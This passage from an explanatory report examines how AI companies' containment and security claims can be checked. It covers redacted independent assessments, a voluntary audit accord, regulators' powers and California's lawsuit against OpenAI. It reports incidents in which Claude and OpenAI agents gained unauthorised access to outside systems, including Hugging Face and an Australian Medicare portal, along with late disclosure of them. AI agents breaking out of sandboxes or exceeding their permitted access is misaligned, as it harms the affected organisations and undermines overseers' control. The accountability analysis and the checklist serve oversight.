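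METR has published a separate assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Over 11 weeks, it examined internal data, interviewed staff and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The assessment doesn't test whether Anthropic can contain its models. METR is also investigating the incidents in which Claude got into real organisations' systems, but that is a different project, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

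An assessor with deep access may still be unable to publish much of its evidence. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was able to disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the details could help others speed up their AI development too.

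Competition is a good reason to hide a research method. A count of sandbox failures doesn't help a competitor build a better model, so competition would be a poor reason to hide it. An assessor negotiating access to security controls could ask for different redaction rules for methods and results.

### Auditors, regulators and a lawsuit

A company can end a voluntary assessment or narrow the next one. In late September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other major developers signed an accord at the White House that commits them to using independent external auditors. OpenAI says its four assessments support its commitments under the accord. The accord is voluntary too, so an auditor who finds a problem may have to rely on publicity or the company's goodwill to get it fixed.

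Some authorities can legally compel companies to accept outside checks. Illinois will require audits from 2028. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and impose fines, even if the company declines to sign an agreement. These powers will help with containment only if the Commission asks about the company's own sandboxes and networks as well as the finished model.

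California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. Even for a company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, a single fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, so a developer might worry more about being found to have misled the public.

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. He also alleges that OpenAI's culture puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. The state still has to prove these claims. OpenAI has acknowledged the Hugging Face break-in and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That figure can't be used to check the state's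 count of 80, because it is a number of organisations rather than incidents.

The lawsuit could reveal more than any of the voluntary assessments. A court can make employees testify and order a company to produce internal messages, regardless of who is on the approved list. But this happens long after the harm, and the parties may settle before much of the evidence becomes public.

### The Medicare portal

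OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI knew about it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

These three dates show two delays. OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to find out about the access, depending on when in August it learned of it. This was a failure of monitoring. It then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government. Better monitoring would not have shortened this second delay, because OpenAI already had the information. OpenAI may have spent some of that time working out what the agents had done, but a company can send a short warning before it finishes investigating.

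The portal's owner needs the warning early because it can check things the AI company can't, such as whether anyone viewed or changed patients' records. It may also lose evidence while it waits. For example, a website that kept its access logs for 60 days would have deleted the logs from 18 June by late August.

OpenAI was much faster with Hugging Face. It announced its involvement the day after discovering it, but Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but an AI company is under much less pressure to speak when nobody else knows about an incident. A framework should therefore set a time limit for warning affected organisations, starting when the company has good reason to suspect unauthorised access, because confirming it can take weeks.

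Outsiders also need to check how a company describes an incident. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its models' break-ins were best understood as the result of misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, and Mowshowitz reports that Amodei agrees the company could have handled it better. An outsider could judge what the models were trying to do from the transcripts, but not from the company's summary alone.

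### A checklist for security claims

| Question about the claim | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Does the limit apply to the models that matter now? | A dated list of the models and environments it covers, and the number of exceptions in force |
| Has a strong attacker tried to break it? | The number of attempts and escapes, the model that made them, and whether its refusals were off |
| Has an outsider tested the real control? | The assessor's own account of the scope, the dates, who paid and what it could not see |
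| Did the company fix what the tests found? | A second test by the people who found the flaw |
| What did the company remove from the report? | A statement from the assessor on whether its conclusions depend on redacted evidence |
| Can the company stop a model in time? | The time from breach to halt in an unannounced drill, including one at night or on a weekend |
| Does it warn the people affected? | For each incident, the dates of the access, the discovery and the first warning |
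| What happens if the claim is false? | The law or contract that applies, and the name of the body that can enforce it |
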